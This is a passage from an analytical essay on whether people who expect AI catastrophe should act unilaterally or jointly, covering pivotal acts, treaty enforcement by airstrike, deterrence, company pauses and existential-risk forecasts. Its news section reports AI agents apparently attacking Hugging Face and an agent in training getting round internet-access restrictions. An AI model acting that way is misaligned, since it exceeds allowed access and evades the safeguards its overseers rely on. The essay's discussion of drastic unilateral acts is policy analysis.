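More pessimistic people need more confidence that countries will agree before they prefer the joint plan. But the required chance of agreement never exceeds 20%, because the joint plan, if it goes ahead, is five times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as acting alone. Someone who thinks agreement is unlikely can therefore still have good reason to work for it. If she thinks it is almost impossible, she will favour acting alone, and her judgment of whether others will cooperate will then matter as much as her forecast of the catastrophe.

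Someone who expects catastrophe might hope to avoid the choice by seeking agreement first and keeping a unilateral "pivotal act" in reserve. Critch's argument about intentions counts against this, because rivals who learn about the reserve plan may start racing and become less willing to sign anything. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* complained that Critch had never shown that acting alone was harder than persuading all the major governments to act together. Critch replied that the commenter was still ignoring the effects the intention has before the act. His reply explains why acting alone is harder than it looks, but it does not show that governments would act in time.

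The participants also disagreed about whether pessimism is what makes a pivotal act attractive. One commenter on Critch's second post thought that people who consider doom very likely may favour acts that make outcomes more variable, while somewhat more optimistic people see less reason to. The commenter put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at perhaps 2–5%. The commenter who had replied about "safer" agreed with the general point but said it did not apply, because a pivotal act is more like the key to a particular lock than a desperate last gamble. If so, a moderate optimist who believed that nothing else would work would also want to carry out the act.

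The same commenter wanted people to discuss pivotal acts openly even if a process would be better. If humanity needs a pivotal act, it will do better with a plan that people have debated for years than with one that a frightened company invents at the last minute. The commenter's example was using AGI to run thousands of fast copies of the best human minds, which could watch AI projects around the world and step in only where necessary. A company with such a plan would frighten its rivals, as Critch says, but researchers who study the idea in public and have no machine to carry it out give rivals much less to fear.

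### Force behind a treaty

In March 2023 Yudkowsky proposed a joint measure that would also rely on force. More than a thousand people had signed an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He wrote in TIME that he had not signed it because it asked for too little. He wanted all large training runs to stop indefinitely and worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Countries would track every GPU sold and cap the computing power used in training, lowering the cap as methods improved.

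Yudkowsky then considered a country outside the agreement that was building a large cluster of GPUs. He wrote that the countries in the agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that he wanted the world to threaten uncooperative countries with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant conventional strikes, and that the nuclear risk would come from the targeted country's retaliation. He still supports the taboo on using nuclear weapons first.

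How reasonable this sounds depends heavily on the baseline risk from AI. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an online copy of the article, said that nearly everyone would find the proposal deranged if that risk were about 1%, and would support it if the risk were 50% or more. Suppose, for example, that destroying a datacentre removes its danger completely but has a 5% chance of starting a war that ends civilisation. The strike improves the chance of survival only if leaving the datacentre alone has more than a 5% chance of ending civilisation. The strike is five times as dangerous as the datacentre if that chance is 1%, and a tenth as dangerous if it is 50%.

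Many people accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. In an addendum to the article, he answered that every law ultimately rests on force, since people who break it may go to prison, and guards may shoot those who try to escape. He thought writers should admit this openly. But he thought lawful force was importantly different from unlawful force, even though some laws are bad. He opposes many restrictions on building houses, for instance, but thinks it would harm society to shoot the councillor who enforces them.

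The charge that Yudkowsky had called for violence returned in April 2026, after the attack on Altman's home. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, the podcast host Liron Shapira debated it with John Alioto, an AI engineer who considered Yudkowsky's article violent rhetoric. Shapira said that he too would accept airstrikes as a last resort against a country that violated a treaty the world had voted for, and that any strictly enforced treaty works this way. Alioto replied that Shapira was misstating Yudkowsky's position. Shapira's comparison does leave out countries outside the agreement, which Yudkowsky's article specifically mentions and which would not be breaking a promise of their own.

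### States that never signed

Yudkowsky concedes that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and calls a threat against other countries "extraordinary". He thinks the threat is necessary because a treaty that relied on every country joining voluntarily would never work. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* likewise says an agreement must cover the whole world, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere.

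Yudkowsky cites Israel's 1981 destruction of Osirak, Iraq's unfinished nuclear reactor, as a precedent. He thinks Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. A commenter agreed that Israel had made the right decision but pointed out that no treaty authorised the strike and that it was illegal under international law. The commenter added that nuclear weapons spread less than many experts had feared, even though countries never signed an agreement to bomb anyone building a reactor. Osirak is therefore a precedent for acting alone and gives little support to the idea that a coalition can enforce its rules on outsiders.

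A coalition that strikes a country outside its treaty still acts unilaterally, unless a body entitled to decide for that country has approved. The United Nations Security Council could be such a body, since countries that join the United Nations accept its authority over threats to peace. But because each permanent member can veto its decisions, the Council could hardly authorise a strike against one of them. If the coalition went ahead anyway, it would have no more right to decide for the country it attacked than a single member acting alone.

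A coalition whose members judge the danger separately is less likely to attack a datacentre by mistake than its most alarmed member would be alone. The country it attacks has not consented, but that country's government may also be acting unilaterally, since the people its datacentre puts at risk have not consented either. The coalition could argue that it is defending itself, but fear alone would not justify a first strike under Walzer's test.

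Yudkowsky wants countries to make enforcement predictable by announcing it in advance. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* considers a case in which North Korea steals chips and builds a secret datacentre. He thinks other countries should say clearly that they are terrified and will destroy the datacentre with conventional weapons if it is not shut down, because wars have started when governments misunderstood such warnings. He expects North Korea would not respond with nuclear weapons. A clear warning lets a government avoid an attack, but does not give that government a say in the rule.

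He also compares his proposal to the agreements that limited the spread of nuclear weapons, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated although they hated each other. His draft treaty would gather the specialised chips in a limited number of datacentres under international supervision, which would make hidden projects easier to notice. If the great powers all took part, they could put pressure on a smaller country in many ways before anyone considered an airstrike. The question of how to deal with countries outside the treaty should also arise less often as more of them sign.

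### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang say they think states might restrain one another even without such a treaty. They describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which they compare to nuclear deterrence. If a state tries to dominate the others by building a superhuman AI, it must expect them to sabotage the project. A state that believes this threat may decide not to try.

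The three say they are not calling for attacks, just as people who analysed nuclear deterrence were not calling for nuclear war. They believe states already have the means to disable rival AI projects, including cyberattacks, and a reason to threaten to do so. They suggest ways to keep the resulting standoff stable. They contrast this with a pivotal act, which a non-state group might carry out. Under deterrence, several states keep the power to stop one another, and none needs to build a superintelligence first.

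Deterrence could appeal to a pessimist because it does not require trust. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists it as a promising strategy, especially if there is strong evidence that an AI catastrophe is imminent or that a rival is close to decisive superiority while people still have little ability to limit the risks. If each state can hold back the others, all of them slow down, whereas in a race each state speeds up while trying to slow its rivals. But the paper finds it implausible that deterrence would stop progress permanently. Deterrence might therefore satisfy a pessimist who needs more time, but it would not satisfy one who wants AI development to end.

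The first risk the paper describes is military escalation. A government that loses an important project to sabotage may retaliate, and its rival may respond in turn. The danger could grow as AI companies improve their security, which also protects powerful AI from thieves. If their projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could make credible threats only with missiles, a situation the paper describes as dangerously unstable.

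Mistakes are also a problem, because any state that can disable a project can do so alone. Suppose five states each have a 3% chance every year of wrongly concluding that they must disable a rival's harmless project. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them attacks by mistake is 14% in any given year and 78% over ten years. The most frightened state attacks first, as in the unilateralist's curse. A single act of sabotage might do little lasting damage, but each one could start a conflict between nuclear powers.

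A state could reduce mistakes by letting rivals inspect its projects, though it might then have to reveal what it most wants to hide. States could also agree on what they would treat as a dangerous project, but they would then be negotiating the sort of rules that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Holding back alone

Mistakenly holding back alone usually does less damage than mistakenly taking drastic action. A company that pauses because it has overestimated the danger loses money, and its customers lose a useful product for a while. If a saboteur makes the same mistake, other people suffer the damage. A pessimist therefore needs much stronger evidence to justify an attack than to justify holding back, as long as her restraint does not make others more dangerous.

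Suppose five companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total chance is 41%. If one stops and the others carry on as before, the total falls to 34%. But if the other four take over its customers, hire its staff and speed up, the total returns to 41% once each company's risk reaches about 12.3%. A careful company reduces the total even less by stopping. If its risk is only 2%, stopping lowers the total by just over one percentage point, and the others cancel that reduction if their risks rise from 10% to about 10.5%.

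Companies that consider themselves unusually careful can use this reasoning to justify continuing. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change makes sense if the competitor is more dangerous and would take advantage of the pause, but Anthropic has an interest in believing both.

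The argument applies differently when a company's own system is out of control. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

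In September OpenAI stopped more of its work after an agent in training got round a restriction on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI announced that it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The pause reduced the danger from OpenAI's own agents whatever its rivals did, much as an airline can make its passengers safer by grounding faulty aircraft while other airlines keep flying.

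Slowing the whole industry is harder to do alone. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of development, and for countries to cooperate. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others, and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. A company can do this on its own, but it needs other companies to coordinate the pace of development.

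According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models. His example shows that a company can hold back a product for its own reasons and still reject a joint limit.

A conditional promise could help companies that are afraid to pause first. In 2023, a commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* proposed that countries and companies commit to pausing once enough others had made the same commitment. No signatory would have to pause alone, or even think that doing so was a good idea. But the participants would have to decide how many signatories were enough and find a way to check that the others had stopped. If one important company or country refused to sign, the promise might never take effect.

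By early October 2026 the companies had agreed to less than Amodei wanted. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The United States and China had also agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, and Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

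## How reliable the belief in catastrophe is, and how much doubt changes the answer

The engineers, a company planning a pivotal act and a coalition enforcing a treaty all rely on a forecast that may be wrong. Doubt about the forecast can reverse the decision, and a short calculation gives the amount needed.

### Averaging two views of the danger

Take the act with a 5% rescue chance and a 20% harm chance. Suppose someone considering it cannot decide between two accounts of the danger, one that puts the baseline probability at 95% and one that puts it at 10%. If the first is right, the act raises the chance of survival by 3.75 percentage points. If the second is right, the act lowers it by 17.5. If w is her confidence in the first account, the average effect in percentage points is

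change in the chance of survival = 3.75w − 17.5(1 − w)

This is positive only if w is above 17.5/21.25, or about 82%. She needs to be that sure because the loss from acting on the wrong account is nearly five times the gain from acting on the right one.

She gets the same answer by averaging the two baselines first. At 82% confidence in the higher figure, her all-things-considered probability is about 80%, which is the break-even probability for this act. The methods agree because each extra point of baseline probability improves the act's effect by the same quarter of a point.

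The shortcut fails if the two accounts also differ on what the act would do. Suppose that under the first account the act has only a 3% chance of rescue, because the danger is harder to stop. She then needs to be about 90% sure of that account for acting to help on average.

The common reminder that pessimists might be wrong is useful only to those who haven't already allowed for error. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 85%, having given 88% to the first account and 12% to the second, has already done so, and lowering her figure again would count the same doubt twice. By her estimate, the act gains 1.25 points. The reminder matters a great deal to someone acting on an own-model probability, like the chief engineer. Her 80% fell to 45% once she allowed for the chance that her arguments were unsound, which turned the flight from a gain into a loss.

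A critic can still object that 12% is too little doubt for the pessimist at 85%, but the critic needs evidence, such as a poor record of similar forecasts or disagreement from people who know as much as the pessimist does.

### What informed people expect from AI

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, states that AI Impacts emailed nearly 20,000 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 replies. The survey asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three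 versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at these venues. The answers also depended on how questions were worded. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave a date of 2098 when asked about the automation of every occupation. AI Impacts cannot fully explain the gap. In the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

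Estimates vary widely around the median. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that answers to an earlier round ranged from 0% to 100%. The paper also put the question to 241 language models. Their median was the same 10%, and nine tenths of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' agreement is weak evidence for that figure, since they learned from much the same human writing.

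Forecasters were less worried in the past. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts on particular dangers and the rest "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

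Public estimates by individuals go much higher. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, gave his in September 2026, the day after a colleague resigned in protest at the company's work. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his post: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that this was not an official Anthropic estimate, and that he considered the risk from current models low. Other figures appear in Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, and Torres's *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025).

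| Person | What the estimate covers | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% | CBS News |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | AI kills all humans within a decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | International Business Times |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | About 10% | Torres |
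| Dario Amodei | A catastrophic outcome | 10% to 25% | Scribner |
| Elon Musk | "p(doom)" | About 20% | Scribner |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Annihilation | Over 95% | Torres |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "p(doom)" | 99.99% | Scribner |

These figures do not all describe the same event. An existential catastrophe can include a permanent loss of human control that leaves people alive, and some estimates cover much smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so these estimates cannot justify a gamble with everyone's life.

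Most of the people in the table should refuse the act with a 5% rescue chance and a 20% harm chance, if they treat their estimates as baselines. If the probability of catastrophe is 10%, the act lowers the chance of avoiding it by 17.5 percentage points, and even at 25% it lowers that chance by almost 14. People who estimate 1% and people who estimate 20% should therefore make the same decision. Only Yudkowsky's and Yampolskiy's estimates are above the act's break-even probability, and Yudkowsky doubts that any desperate act has even a 5% chance of working.

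That disagreement does matter for a safer act. With a 20% rescue chance and a 1% harm chance, the break-even probability of catastrophe is just under 5%. A researcher who accepts the 2024 survey's median of 10% would favour the act, while the median superforecaster in 2022 would oppose it.

People who see some danger also disagree about policy. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a survey reported in November 2026 in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted after a year of incidents, though the two surveys had different questions and respondents.

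### What track records show

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) later checked the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by mid-2025. The forecasters had underestimated AI progress. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

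This supports the more worried forecasters, because one reason for low estimates of the risk was the belief that powerful AI was far away. But fast progress does not necessarily mean danger. A forecaster could be badly wrong about how AI would perform in mathematics competitions and still be right that capable machines will stay under control.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, expecting cheaper hydrogen and far more carbon capture than there turned out to be. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. People who forecast well did not give noticeably higher or lower estimates of long-term risk than people who forecast badly. Their short-term records therefore give little reason to trust either side on extinction.

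Predictions of destruction have a poor record. Soon after the Second World War, the physicist Richard Feynman, who had worked on the atomic bomb, sat in a New York restaurant thinking about how much of the city such a bomb would flatten. He saw people building bridges and roads and thought they were crazy because the work was useless. Almost forty years later, he wrote that he had been wrong and was glad other people had the sense to carry on.

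Feynman's mistake is better evidence against some forecasts than others. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 10% every year, the chance of avoiding one for forty years would have been about 1.5%. At 1% a year, it would have been about 67%. So forty years without a nuclear war count heavily against Feynman's expectation of early ruin, but hardly at all against an estimate of 1% a year, which still adds up to a 63% risk over a century. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that either survival or extinction can happen even when it was unlikely.

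If New York had been destroyed, people elsewhere could have recorded that Feynman was right. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. If a thousand planets each face a 50% risk of extinction this century and another thousand each face a 1% risk, about 500 of the first group and 990 of the second will still have historians a century later. All of those historians will find an unbroken record of survival.

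Philosophers disagree about what such a historian should conclude. Some say she can learn nothing from the record, because she could not have observed anything else. Others say she should lean towards thinking her planet is safe, since most surviving historians live on safe planets. John Leslie compared her to a prisoner whom a whole firing squad has missed. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Even if Leslie's comparison is right, surviving past centuries is weak evidence about a technology that did not exist then.

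Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects instead that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes her, and the article notes that the predictions of extinction contain few details. Her objection is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who says the risk is 0.4%. Hinton admits this about his own figures. According to Scribner, he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is giving a "gut feeling".

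### When equals disagree

If track records cannot identify the better forecasters, a pessimist has to decide how much weight to give to people who seem as well informed as she is. In a standard example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45.

On the conciliatory view, each friend should treat the two answers as about equally likely, because neither has any reason, apart from the disagreement itself, to think the other made the mistake. On the steadfast view, which Thomas Kelly defended in 2005, the friend who calculated correctly may keep her answer, because she should believe what the evidence supports, and it supports $43 however many people misread it.

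If a pessimist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% meets an equally reliable sceptic who puts it at 10%, the simplest conciliatory rule would have her average the two and move to 52.5%. At that probability, an act with a 5% rescue chance and a 20% harm chance lowers the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe by nearly 7 percentage points. Averaging log odds instead would give 59%, still far below the 80% at which the act breaks even. In a larger group divided between those two estimates, the simple average passes 80% only if there are at least five pessimists for every sceptic, while three are enough if the group averages log odds.

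Conciliation can make people's estimates more extreme. Suppose two people start at even odds and each discovers a different fact that makes catastrophe four times as likely relative to safety. Each will put the chance of catastrophe at 80%. If the facts are independent, the two should end up at odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, after sharing them. Averaging their estimates would leave them at 80%, which is too low because it reflects only one of the two facts. Pessimists who learned the same facts from the same books cannot combine their estimates this way.

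Hinton has said that his own impression of the risk is above 50%, but that he offers 10% to 20% because other people he respects think the risk is lower. Either figure would rule out the act.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among the worried and 0.12% among the sceptics. The two groups discussed the arguments at length, but neither moved much towards the other.

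The two groups expected fairly similar developments up to 2030. They disagreed more about what would happen afterwards and about how much evidence an extraordinary prediction needs. Ignorance of the other side's arguments did not seem to explain the disagreement. When FRI asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction and major falls in population or well-being, the sceptics put the probability at 30% and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon things would go wrong and how severe the outcome would be.

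When people disagree this deeply, it is hard to say who counts as an equal. The philosopher Adam Elga, who defends giving equal weight to the views of equals, points out that in some disputes people disagree about so many connected matters that neither side may regard the other as equally reliable. A worried expert can say that superforecasters know too little about AI, and a superforecaster can answer that the experts are alarmed partly because people who fear AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers.

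The steadfast view does not help a pessimist much in practice. It lets her keep her belief only if she has reasoned correctly, and people who have made a mistake usually feel just as certain as people who haven't. Before doing something irreversible, she can ask how often people as confident as she is, facing as much informed opposition, have turned out to be right. FRI found that the median of the tournament's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast. That is a good reason to give other people's estimates some weight, even if she believes she has the better argument.

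### When the argument may be wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined a related problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Scientists sometimes calculate that the chance of a disaster is minute, as they did before switching on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. The calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

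P(disaster) = P(disaster if A) × P(A) + P(disaster if not A) × P(not A)

An argument might imply a risk of one in a billion but have a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be 1%. The overall risk would then be about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the calculated figure. Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that exploded with about two and a half times the power they had predicted, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute.

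The same formula limits very high estimates. Suppose an argument implies that catastrophe is 99.99% certain, and that without the argument a person would put the risk at 10%. If the argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, her overall probability is about 95.5%. To stay above 99%, she would have to think the argument had at most about a 1.1% chance of being wrong. That much confidence is hard to justify for an argument about machines that nobody has built yet.

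This still leaves extreme pessimists far from the middle. The person in the example could give her argument a 22% chance of being wrong and still put the risk above 80%. If she would put the risk at 50% without the argument, she could give it a 40% chance of being wrong. Critics who assume that refuting one argument removes the danger are putting the remaining risk at zero, and they need to justify that too.

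Émile Torres, who is sceptical of predictions of AI doom, warns that detailed stories seem believable but become less probable with every detail. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has only an 11% chance of coming true. This is a reason to doubt any particular story, but a catastrophe may be possible by many routes. Ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, would together give a 40% chance of it. Hinton relies on there being many routes when he says that, besides the methods he lists, an AI would have "countless other ways" to get rid of people.

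Some objections apply to several routes to catastrophe at once. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that some AI systems improve parts of their own machinery, but argues that this is radically different from a process that keeps making itself more intelligent without human direction. A pessimist who finds him convincing should lower her estimate of the chance of a runaway machine, but he gives her less reason to change her mind about people using AI to make weapons. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more broadly that even a process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some further means of killing the scattered survivors. That lowers the chance of extinction but may not change the chance of collapse.

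### Whether to wait

A pessimist who is unsure of her forecast may be able to learn more before deciding. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when an act cannot be undone, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. Comparing only acting now with never acting leaves out that value.

Suppose that if the person choosing between baselines of 95% and 10% waits, she will find out for certain which is right, and will act only if it is 95%. The table gives the effect on survival in percentage points.

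| Her confidence in the 95% baseline | Effect of acting now | Effect of waiting, if she can still act later | Chance of losing the opportunity at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −4.75 | +2.25 | She should never act now |
| 85% | +0.56 | +3.19 | 82% |
| 90% | +1.63 | +3.38 | 52% |
| 95% | +2.69 | +3.56 | 25% |
| 99% | +3.54 | +3.71 | 5% |

At 90% confidence, acting now would improve the chance of survival, but waiting would improve it about twice as much. She should act immediately only if the chance of losing the opportunity by waiting is more than 52%. She has less to learn as she becomes more certain, and at 99% even a small chance of losing the opportunity outweighs the value of learning more.

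Real evidence is rarely decisive. If it points to the correct baseline only 80% of the time, waiting at 90% confidence is worth 2.35 points, still more than acting now. If it points the right way only 60% of the time, waiting is worth no more than acting now, because her confidence would stay above 82% whatever she found, and the evidence could not change her decision.

Participants in FRI's study searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. They expected one of the best questions to narrow a gap of roughly twenty percentage points by only about one. If they were right, a pessimist who waits until 2030 will probably find the argument over AI still unsettled. She might learn more about her own act, for instance by testing on a small scale whether it would work.

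Waiting also exposes people to the danger. Suppose the worse account means a 95% chance of catastrophe over ten years, or about 26% a year if the yearly chance is constant. If that account is right, a year's delay reduces the benefit of the act from 3.75 points to about 2.5. Someone who is 90% sure of the account should still wait a year for decisive evidence, but someone who is 95% sure should act now.

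Estimates of the time left vary as much as estimates of the danger. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). If he is right, some chances to prevent it may soon be gone. For example, a government that can inspect three large datacentres this year may face thirty hidden ones in a few years, so if it waits for better evidence, it may get that evidence too late to act on it.

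But a person's belief that her last chance is about to pass can be wrong in the same way as her forecast, and the two mistakes reinforce each other. If she overestimates how fast the danger is growing, she will think she has less time to check her estimate. Before giving up the chance to learn more, the engineers should ask what would stop them from flying next year. If they will still have their aircraft and the climate will not have passed the point where sulphate stops being useful, an 80% forecast of collapse within decades gives them no reason to fly this summer.

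## Whether expecting catastrophe makes people take risks

The evidence is indirect because researchers can't run an experiment in which the world might end. Psychologists have studied people who stand to lose money or fall into poverty, and other researchers have asked people who expect a disaster what they would support. Some of these people take more risks than others do and some take fewer, depending partly on who they expect the disaster to affect.

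### Gambling to avoid a loss

For *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States imaginary choices about money. In one choice, 80% of 95 respondents preferred a guaranteed 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When they turned the gains into losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a guaranteed loss of 3,000. The gamble was worse on average, with an expected loss of 3,200, but it left a one in five chance of losing nothing. Psychologists call this switch from caution about gains to gambling over losses the reflection effect.

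Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the 20 original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts. Most findings held up, though usually in a weaker form. The reflection effect was the least reliable. Two of the five comparisons that tested it, including the one between 3,000 and 4,000, gave the original result in every country. The weakest gave it in only three, because respondents overall were evenly split whether they stood to gain or to lose.

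A pessimist who thinks the world is almost certainly lost also has to choose between a gamble and a near-certain loss. But if the loss is extinction, a failed gamble cannot make it worse, so she may have reason to gamble even without any special taste for risk. The reflection effect matters more for disasters that people could make worse. Suppose a climate collapse will kill three billion people unless someone acts, and the act has a 20% chance of preventing all the deaths and an 80% chance of raising the toll to four billion. The act would kill 200 million more people on average, yet most people would take it if they made choices about lives the way Kahneman and Tversky's respondents made choices about money.

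People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight. Ruggeri and colleagues report that most people find the difference between 1% and 2% more meaningful than the difference between 51% and 52%, which resembles measuring probability in log odds. This tendency could make a pessimist overvalue an act that raises the chance of survival from 1% to 2%. It could also make her overrate a small chance of harm, so it does not always encourage risk-taking.

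The respondents knew the exact odds and were choosing only for themselves. Someone deciding whether to cool the planet has neither advantage.

### People close to ruin

People can usually recover from losing some money, but it is harder to recover from a loss that leaves them unable to pay for food or rent. In *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?*, De Courson and Nettle (2021) call the level of resources below which people can't pay for such basic needs the desperation threshold. The idea comes from research on how animals feed. A small bird with just enough food to survive a winter night should avoid risks, while a bird without enough should take risks to find more, because otherwise it will starve.

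In De Courson and Nettle's computer model, each simulated person can work alone and break even, cooperate with others for a modest profit, or steal from people who cooperate. Under the model's standard settings, a thief has a two-thirds chance of gaining 5 units and a one-third chance of losing 10, so stealing gains nothing on average. Stealing is still the best choice for anyone below the threshold, because it is the quickest way back above. Doubling the punishment barely changes this, since someone already below the threshold has little more to lose. People a little above the threshold should take no risks at all, not even the risk of cooperating with trustworthy partners.

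The best choice also depends on whether bad fortune tends to pass. The model's agents have to be much poorer before they steal if they can expect their resources to recover anyway. A pessimist likewise has less reason to gamble if the danger is likely to shrink by itself.

The model describes what would be sensible, and experiments have tested whether people behave that way. In experiments by Mishra and Lalumière, participants needed a minimum score to pass the task, and they shifted towards riskier options as the safe option became less likely to get them there. Nobody else lost anything when those gambles failed, so *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (Radkani, Holton and colleagues, 2023) used an online game in which the risky choice was to steal from other players.

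Across four experiments, 1,000 British and American adults played in groups of eight for points they could exchange for money. In most versions, players lost part of their payment for every round below a threshold. In the third experiment, a player who stole was equally likely to gain 10 points or to lose 15, or 30 if the punishment was harsh. When the threshold was 200 points, falling below it made the odds of stealing about 3.3 times as high, but falling below 200 made no difference when there was no threshold.

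The second experiment gave only weak evidence for the same pattern, and the difference arose at least partly because players above the threshold stole less. Harsher punishment seemed to deter desperate players a little, which the model did not predict.

These results suggest that people may become more willing to harm others when they have little left to lose. But nobody could win more than a few pounds or dollars. In the fourth experiment, many players who started below the threshold rose above it during the game, and four rounds of successful cooperation were enough to do so. Thieves also kept what they stole, whereas a pessimist acting for everyone's benefit has a different motive. She might hesitate because she would be solely responsible for the damage, as some participants did in Lewis and colleagues' experiments.

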